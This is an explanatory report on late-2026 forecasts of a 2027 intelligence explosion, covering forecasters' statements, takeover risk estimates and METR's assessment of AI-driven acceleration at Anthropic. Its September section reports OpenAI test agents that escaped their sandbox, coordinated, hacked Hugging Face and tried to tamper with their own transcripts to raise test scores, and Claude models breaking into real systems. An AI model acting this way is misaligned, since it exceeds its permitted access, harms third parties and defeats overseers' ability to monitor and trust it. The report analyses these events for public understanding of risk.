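# Warnings in late 2026 of an intelligence explosion in 2027

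## What was said in November 2026 and how to read it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that each advance brings the next one sooner. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then take over the research. The idea is more than sixty years old, but in the autumn of 2026 people began forecasting an intelligence explosion for 2027, including some who had worked inside the leading AI companies.

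In November 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones collected statements by AI safety figures who think AI may soon improve itself faster than people can follow. Daniel Kokotajlo said that this appears to be coming in 2027. Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster, or of the overthrow of a government, within six months. These are separate predictions about different events with different deadlines, and neither gives a numerical probability. Both men made fuller statements that month, with numbers and conditions, and those are a better guide to what they think.

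### Where the two statements come from

Kokotajlo founded and runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, risking millions of dollars of equity so that he could speak openly about safety. He is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that narrates the arrival of superhuman AI and has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race.

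His remark most likely goes back to a post of 10 November 2026, which he wrote with five co-authors and whose full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that could replace a company's human researchers, will likely arrive at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The biggest influence on their forecast was a new estimate, by the AI evaluation group METR, of how fast the AI company Anthropic is improving its models. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. Their forecast is for the arrival of this system rather than for the explosion named in the title. They expect the system to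 set off the explosion, which is reasonable enough, but that is a further step in the argument.

Christiano led research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Headlines since then have usually called him an "OpenAI board member". He also took a seat on the foundation's safety and security committee, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's coverage. He said that joining implied no particular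 endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's current safety practices.

The closest match to his six-month remark is in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November, in which Christiano spoke as a private citizen. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he described a move from hypothetical danger to "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". Patel asked whether he meant a risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of institutions or infrastructure against the will of the people responsible for them, and Christiano said yes. When asked for a figure, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%.

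He did say "a reasonable chance" in the same conversation, but he was talking about developers producing AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. The title Patel chose is about AIs that *can* overthrow the government, which describes an ability. The months, the reasonable chance and the government in the Mother Jones version therefore all appear in the interview, but in connection with different things. "Reasonable chance" might mean 10% or 40%, so the figures Christiano gave Patel are a better starting point for working out what he would bet.

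He had already given other figures a few days earlier at the Hinton Lectures, a series in Toronto hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The lectures ran over three evenings, 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Christiano told the audience that for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. Gibbs (2026) put that line at the top of a Newsweek report, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. When Anderson Cooper interviewed Christiano on cable television later in November, he opened by reading the line back to him (Hopkins 2026, *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim*).

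### The idea of an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described what he called an "intelligence explosion". He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

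Good's argument begins with what people now call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The forecasters of 2026 begin earlier, with AI that is good at AI research but need not outdo people in fields such as law or diplomacy. In their account, this fairly narrow AI starts the explosion, which then produces superintelligence. Someone can therefore expect an explosion to begin in 2027 and still be unsure whether superintelligence will exist by the end of that year.

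Automating AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, though. Suppose, with invented figures, that each large improvement doubles the speed of research and the first takes twelve months. If later improvements are no harder, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole series, however long, fits inside 24 months. If each improvement is instead twice as hard as the one before, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra speed, and every improvement takes twelve months. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows down even with machines doing all the work. In practice some limit, such as the supply of computing power for experiments, would stop the acceleration in the first case long before research became infinitely fast. People who agree that AI will soon do most AI research can therefore still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion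 will follow.

The process also has no single starting moment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) still finds it useful to speak of a point when recursive self-improvement has clearly begun in earnest. He means that humans are less and less involved, progress is speeding up, and there is good reason to expect the acceleration to continue through what would once have been many years of progress.

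### From automated coding to physical harm

Forecasters have divided progress toward superintelligence into milestones, and the AI Futures Project defines the early ones by what a company would choose. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using for coding. At this milestone, people still decide what to build and which experiments to run.

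A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) makes those decisions too. A company would rather have it working alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, not just research, so it could automate all white-collar work. Superintelligence is far better than those experts.

No company will face these choices in such a pure form. Staff and AI systems will work together throughout, and nobody will be able to name the day an SAR arrived. Two well-informed people looking at the same laboratory could date its arrival months apart, which is a problem for forecasts that depend on whether something happens in December or March.

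Writers also use the names loosely. Mowshowitz at one point uses "superintelligence" for anything from an SAR upwards. Patel (2026), introducing a later conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The post that Kokotajlo had signed seventeen days earlier is more guarded. In it, Lifland and colleagues call an SAR likely in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Superintelligence in the strict sense is a step beyond TED-AI. Kokotajlo may well expect it in 2027 too, but Patel's summary leaves out that Kokotajlo's own team gave the easier milestone roughly even odds.

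All of these are things AI could do, but what it actually does and what happens to people as a result follow a separate timetable. Mowshowitz distinguishes the development of a capability from its effect on the physical world, and both from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A visible AI takeover and the death of everyone are two further, separate events. In the usual story, loss of control follows superintelligence and physical harm follows loss of control, but the order is not fixed. AI systems could hold decisive influence over institutions for some time while daily life looked normal. An accident or attack involving a weaker system could kill a great many people and leave every government in place.

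In the Mother Jones version, Christiano's warning is about a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrow. The chance that at least one of them happens is at least as high as the chance of either alone, and may be much higher. A reader who remembers only the overthrow will therefore think the warning claims more than it does.

"By 2027" accordingly means something different for each milestone:

- An Automated Coder in 2027 would change the work of a few companies, and outsiders would notice mainly that new models came faster.
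- A Superhuman AI Researcher in December 2027 would mean an explosion that was only starting as the year ended, with most of its consequences in 2028 or later.
- TED-AI in 2027 would mean machines able to do all office work, in a world where most offices probably still had staff, because organisations take time to change.
- A takeover in 2027 would mean the end of human control, possibly without anyone knowing it yet. Mowshowitz calls it a realistic possibility, although unlikely, that humanity passes the point of no return in that year.

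"By 2027" is also ambiguous, because it can mean before the year begins or before it ends. The AI Futures Project instead writes "before 2028", which has only one meaning.

### Event, date, probability and condition

A complete forecast includes an event, a date by which it will happen, a probability and any condition the forecast depends on. News reports often omit one or two of these and leave readers to fill them in. Two simple calculations help show how much difference that makes.

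Take date and probability together. Imagine a forecaster who holds the following view about when an SAR will arrive. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance that an SAR arrives then | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030–2035 (six years together) | 25% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

In this forecast, the most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, and the median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2029. A newspaper could truthfully report that the forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year, but readers would take that as a prediction for 2027, when she puts the odds at three to one against it. Forecasts of new technology tend to have a median later than the mode because an invention cannot arrive earlier than now but can be decades late.

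In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The November 2026 claim that an SAR will *likely* arrive in 2027 is stronger, because it puts more than half the probability in that one year, so the median now falls there too. It is also about a narrower kind of machine. The new forecast therefore shares only its year with the old one, though "After All" in the post's title could suggest that the team has simply returned to its earlier view.

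Conditions need a different sum. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of an SAR in 2027 "assuming no slowdown". Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that companies or governments do slow AI development, and that in that case the chance of an SAR in 2027 is only 10%. These numbers are invented too. The overall chance weights each case by how likely it is:

P(SAR in 2027) = (0.60 × 0.70) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45

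The 60% forecast assumes no slowdown. Including the chance of a slowdown brings the probability of a SAR below 50%, even though the forecaster has not changed her mind. If a slowdown happens and no SAR appears, that outcome cannot be used afterwards to judge whether the 60% was right.

A slowdown is probably most likely in futures where AI is advancing alarmingly fast, so the futures without one will include a disproportionate number in which progress was disappointing and nobody saw a reason to stop. When forecasters write "assuming no slowdown", they generally mean what would happen if nobody slowed AI development, however alarming it became. That gives a higher probability than the one the formula needs, which covers only the futures where no slowdown happens. Using the higher figure, as most people would, makes the overall chance somewhat too high.

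Here are the main November statements, split into their four parts.

| Speaker and place | Event | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, in Lifland and colleagues | SAR | During 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same post | TED-AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% | Not restated |
| Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence | Within one year | About one in three | Current trajectory, no slowing |
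| Christiano, to Patel | AI takeover | Over the next year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated |
| Christiano, to Patel | AI takeover | The same year | Significantly more than 10% | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much |
| Christiano, Hinton Lectures | Death, enslavement or serious disruption of normal life from misaligned AI | Within a year | "Maybe 20 percent" | None stated |
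| Christiano, Hinton Lectures | AI takeover | None in the sentence | "Something like a coin flip" | The fastest and easiest route to powerful AI |

Christiano's figures range from 10% to 50%, mostly because they describe different things. The 20% covers takeover but also people whose lives are upended by "collateral damage". The 50% applies only if developers build as quickly and as easily as they can. The 10% chance of takeover is consistent with the one-in-three chance of superintelligence, because if takeover requires superintelligence, it can't be the more likely of the two over a given period.

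The coin flip is harder to interpret. On the same assumption, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is inconsistent with an even chance of takeover within that year. Either the coin flip covers a longer period, or the fastest route is much faster than the current trajectory. His wording gives some support to the second reading, since he was describing a deliberate rush, but it does not settle the question.

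News coverage of the lectures left out much of this. The two lecture figures come from a report in the online magazine Futurism, Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*. Its headline continues "in One Year" and omits the 20%. Wilkins opened by saying that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get", over the next year or so, of averting a takeover. Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless path, so if anything they are close to the worst. Wilkins also wrote that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", a date that does not appear in the remark about the people in the room. The claim can be defended as an inference from the 20%, because few people face a similar risk of dying from other causes in a given year, but the inference is Wilkins's own.

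The remark about the room is also about a mode, here the most likely cause of death rather than the most likely year. The most likely of twenty causes can still be improbable.

Smaller slips are easy to miss. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, keeps both the event and the probability. But in November 2026 "next year" suggests the calendar year 2027, while Christiano had said "over the next year", meaning the twelve months from the day he spoke. Gibbs reported him as suggesting that AI may *try* to take over in the next three years, which describes an attempt rather than a successful takeover and a period of three years rather than one. A second Newsweek article, Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reported a different forecast from Christiano, that there is a reasonable chance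 AI progress will start to look risky enough within a year or two that developers change their minds and want to slow it down.

Christiano had been less specific in September, when he joined the Foundation's board. He wrote of a "meaningful risk" that AI would improve so quickly that people lost control of it, disastrously and permanently, "in the very near term". He described the event clearly but gave neither a percentage nor a date. In the same statement, he wrote much more starkly that he expected humanity to lose control permanently, with most people likely to die, if developers build superintelligence without much stronger alignment than they have now. The 凤凰网 headline mentioned the deaths but omitted this condition.

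## The warnings of September 2026 from researchers and AI pioneers

Christiano wrote that September statement two months after an accident at OpenAI that had alarmed state lawmakers and staff at all the leading AI companies. On 9 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one.)

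### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, to work on tests of hacking ability. The agents began coordinating with one another, reached the internet without authorisation, hacked into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, briefly describes the incident. The agents were apparently trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

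Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. According to Fortune (2026), two OpenAI employees told a security conference in August that the incident originated on 7 May, when researchers gave an unreleased model tasks that should have been impossible under the limits of the test environment. On 26 August, OpenAI published the findings of its investigation and two independent research firms published reports, which Forlini (2026) summarised.

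Warnings about losing control of AI had long rested on theory and staged experiments. In this case, agents attacked a real company without being told to. They also worked together and tried to cover their tracks, behaviour that makes AI hard to supervise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of fast development, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training. By 29 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. In early September the sponsors of three state AI safety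 laws called the recent agent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

Security specialists were less inclined to see anything new. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be a more attainable starting point than alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried because thousands of coordinating agents can keep probing a network in a way human attackers cannot.

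In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet, and it blamed operations more than alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. The two explanations are compatible, since the staff's mistake made the real systems reachable and the models then broke into them.

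The incident is good evidence that companies cannot yet reliably contain the agents they test, but not that AI progress is about to accelerate. Someone could find it very alarming and still think an intelligence explosion is decades away. It is relevant to an intelligence explosion because the companies intend to hand AI research to large numbers of agents like these, with fewer and fewer people checking the work.

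### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but felt locked into a race because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly as they would. Coxon told Wired that incidents like the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt him to speak out, but stressed that the problem was broader.

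He wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe" that it "could kill us all by the end of ...". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private.

This forecast of human extinction around 2030 is imprecise, because "could" is compatible with a chance of 1% or of 50%. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that some of the most aggressive timelines already looked plausible to him and that events might slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He gave no probability for that either.

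The posts had more than 115 million views within a day or so. This reach reflected the public's receptiveness more than the argument itself, since researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and few people outside the field had noticed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compared those earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In Lambert (2026), *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, he argued that the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, had since made the public more receptive. Coxon had also arranged publicity through an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast happened to come out the same day.

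Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. That period ends in roughly 2036, some six years after Coxon's. The blogger paddo (2026) soon blurred this difference in *I Agree With Jacob*, giving Hubinger's figure as over 10% "this decade".

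Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote of his colleagues, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods for nudging them towards better behaviour. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected other replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers and that she saw no viable scientific plan for dealing with recursively self-improving AI. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of everyone surviving. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet.

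Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more reserved, saying he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction. But he called the pace of development "frankly terrifying" and thought humanity would need luck to avoid the various ways AI could go badly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called for a slowdown that month, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

The clearest disagreement came from Lambert, who was outside these companies. He considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he thought people should debate the chance of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He never doubted Coxon's sincerity, and he thought a substantial group of employees shared Coxon's views, but he was not sure they were a majority. Replies to a viral post cannot settle that, because people who disagree with a departing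 colleague have good reasons to keep quiet in a week when the departure is drawing so much attention.

### The paper of 28 September

The day after Coxon resigned, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Less than three weeks later, the paper by Chan and colleagues appeared, with Hinton as one of its 22 authors. Olson (2026) reported on it for Axios under the headline *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. It is a research paper with estimates and a long list of references, though some of the coverage made it sound like a petition.

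The paper's authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Dawn Song is a professor at Berkeley and, according to the Wall Street Journal, Meta's vice president of AI research. The remaining authors include the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and several specialists in AI policy. All wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*, so the paper does not represent the position of OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

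Chan and colleagues begin with how much of AI research is already automated. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of the company's research and development that AI carried out with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. According to some tentative extrapolations, AI will be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once AI reaches expert level at a running cost like today's, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now.

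Whether all that labour would set off an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this with r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, holds steady if r is exactly 1, and accelerates as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

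The range from 1.2 to 1.9 is wider than it looks. In the simplest version of the model, in which researchers never duplicate each other's work, the pace of progress grows in proportion to

S^(1 − 1/r)

where S is the efficiency of the software. With r at 1.9, software has to become about four times as efficient before the pace of progress doubles. With r at 1.2, it has to become 64 times as efficient. Both are explosions on paper, but a government would experience them very differently.

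Computing power may be the more serious obstacle. Researchers test new ideas by running experiments, and the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, because researchers can already use very small experiments to predict some results at larger scale, but may learn little from them about what works at the frontier. Training runs are also slow and can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues also consider shortages of data and tasks that resist automation. They conclude that a coherent path to an explosion exists, but that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

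The paper gives no probability or date for an intelligence explosion. The closest it comes is saying that full automation of AI research within the next few years "should be taken seriously". Anyone who cites it to support a 2027 forecast is therefore adding the date. The paper also warns that, after an explosion, capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, humans could lose control of AI, and one state or company could become able to out-think and out-manoeuvre everyone who is supposed to keep it in check.

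Most of the coverage picked up a line from the very end of the paper: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." The warning depends on an explosion having begun, and even then the window only "may" close. Axios ran the story under a title in which the window may close "if AI begins improving itself". That is a much weaker condition, since by the paper's own evidence AI already contributes to improving AI. Olson also wrote that AI able to automate its own improvement "will" create an intelligence explosion, while Chan and colleagues wrote "could". Further down, he did report that they thought it far from certain.

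They want governments to prepare before an explosion begins, because normal lawmaking would be too slow once it was under way. First, companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they oversee the AI doing the research, and what goes wrong. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They also want governments to develop ways to hold an explosion back, including safety requirements for continuing, limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, and the means to shut down particular research runs. Internationally, they suggest sharing incident reports and working out how to verify an agreement to slow down. Finally, they want emergency plans for a loss of control or a sudden shock to employment.

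They do not ask for an immediate pause. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except one it favoured.

### Is insiders' fear evidence?

Many readers of the September warnings reasoned that the people who build AI are afraid of it and are in a position to know whether it is dangerous. This argument is easier to assess if we separate what these people learned at the companies, what they judge as experts, and what they think is right.

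Some of the claims are based on inside knowledge. Coxon had heard how his colleagues talk, and Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Several people at Anthropic confirmed that the fear is real, although this was hardly in their interest when the company was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon himself left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, as he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he still holds equity in OpenAI. This is enough to establish that many people at these companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, but not that they are right.

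Hubinger's 10% and Hinton's are both expert judgements. The value of a judgement depends on the reasons behind it and on how well the person's earlier judgements turned out. Chan and colleagues set out their reasons, so an economist who thinks r is 0.8 can argue the case, whereas critics have much less to examine when a number appears in a post on X.

Coxon was also making a moral appeal to the public and to the colleagues he urged to consider calling for different conditions. In saying "gambling with our lives", he was objecting to the lack of consent as much as to the danger. His appeal is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it does not depend on a precise probability either. If the risk is anywhere near 10%, it is hard to see what entitles a few companies to impose it on everyone else. Readers who share Lambert's view of extinction will not be persuaded, because the objection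 loses most of its force if the risk is negligible.

Insiders' fear is evidence of danger if they would be less afraid when the danger was small. As an example with made-up figures, take someone who starts out thinking there is a 4% chance of catastrophe. If insiders would be this frightened 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it was not, learning of their fear should raise that person's estimate to about 11%. If they would be this frightened 60% of the time even when the danger was not real, the estimate should rise only to about 6%. The disagreement is mostly about how likely insiders would be to feel this afraid even if the danger were not real.

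Lambert and his friends outside the leading AI companies agree that people inside them, especially at Anthropic, work with "a religious energy", and he expects that being immersed in that culture distorts anyone's sense of technical progress. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it presumably attracts people who were already worried. This also weakens Marks's point about seniority. Senior staff have seen more, but they have also spent longer in the same culture, and many were early believers in AI whose careers rose with it. Several employees agreeing with each other on X in the same week also shouldn't be counted as several independent observations.

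The track record is mixed. Lambert concedes that these researchers have repeatedly forecast AI's capabilities better than he could have. But the writer Cal Newport recalls one failed prediction, by an engineer who had left OpenAI and was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*).

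In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Company culture cannot explain those answers, since the survey covered the wider field. But Hubinger's figure is not evidence of inside knowledge either, because researchers with no access to Anthropic's models gave much the same number four years earlier.

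Employees also know little about companies other than their own, but much of the case for racing depends on what rivals might do. Coxon had worked at two AI companies, though at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which colleagues could use to justify pressing ahead. So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was objecting to the race itself rather than reporting misconduct he had witnessed.

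The September paper partly avoids this problem, since its 22 authors come from several companies and many universities. But they are not all independent of one another. Seven had already co-written an article in Science in 2024 about managing extreme risks from AI. The most striking figures on automation come from two Anthropic reports, one of which Clark co-wrote. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the data needed to judge the risk exists only inside the companies, so they want governments to make reporting compulsory.

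## METR's measurement of how fast Anthropic is improving its models

When Chan and colleagues called for compulsory reporting, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was already examining data of this kind at Anthropic. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Most of the forecasts made later that month rest on this estimate.

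### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment by the news site Bot Mutiny. They saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. But as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems, so they relied heavily on figures that Anthropic chose to provide.

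Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR further disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic did so partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

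Anthropic could redact anything non-public. In return, METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Earlier arrangements had given Anthropic more control. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could edit the summary. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of an October review, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In November, Anthropic's redactions removed what METR described as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions.

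### From benchmark scores to a pace of progress

The main evidence left for the public is a graph of Anthropic's models' scores on AECI over time. AECI is the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for progress over several years. Models score near zero on it for a while, climb quickly, and then have almost no questions left to get wrong. The Epoch index gets round this by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together. In simplified form, it assumes that

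expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability exactly matches the difficulty scores 50%. Since models from neighbouring years have taken many of the same tests, the calculation can place a 2024 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if no single test is informative about both.

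The pace of progress is then the slope of the recent line divided by the slope of the earlier one. The recent line on METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, based on figures in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a commenter's page on the forum LessWrong. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the earlier line rose by about 15 points a year. So a gap of 1.5 points between two models represents about five weeks of work at the old pace and less than three at the new one.

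All this assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom, which is hard to verify because capability has no natural unit. dprkay also wonders whether the index is biased towards straight lines. People design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and companies train models in response to the latest benchmarks, so the scores might rise steadily even if the models' underlying ability did not.

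### An estimate of about two

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its results were:

| Basis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

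The 95% interval makes the estimate look firmer than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after an analyst has chosen a method. Other methods gave results as low as 1.1x, which is barely an acceleration. METR's overall judgement allows for more uncertainty than the interval does and draws on evidence other than AECI, much of which Anthropic redacted. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes that judgement to "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment, so some may not share it.

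METR gave two possible explanations for why its estimate fell to 1.4x when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact of a low starting rate. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would make the comparison misleading. The first explanation supports the lower estimate, and the second presumably supports the higher one. The published scores are not enough to tell which is right.

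At 1.9x, Anthropic made as much progress in the twelve months to October 2026 as it would have made in roughly two years at its former pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has argued that its researchers' work must have sped up by far more than its progress did.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, comes from AI. The rest could come from things like good hires, more chips or a lucky idea. If the pace has doubled and the 80% refers to the extra progress, AI would have added 0.8 times the original pace and everything else 0.2 times.

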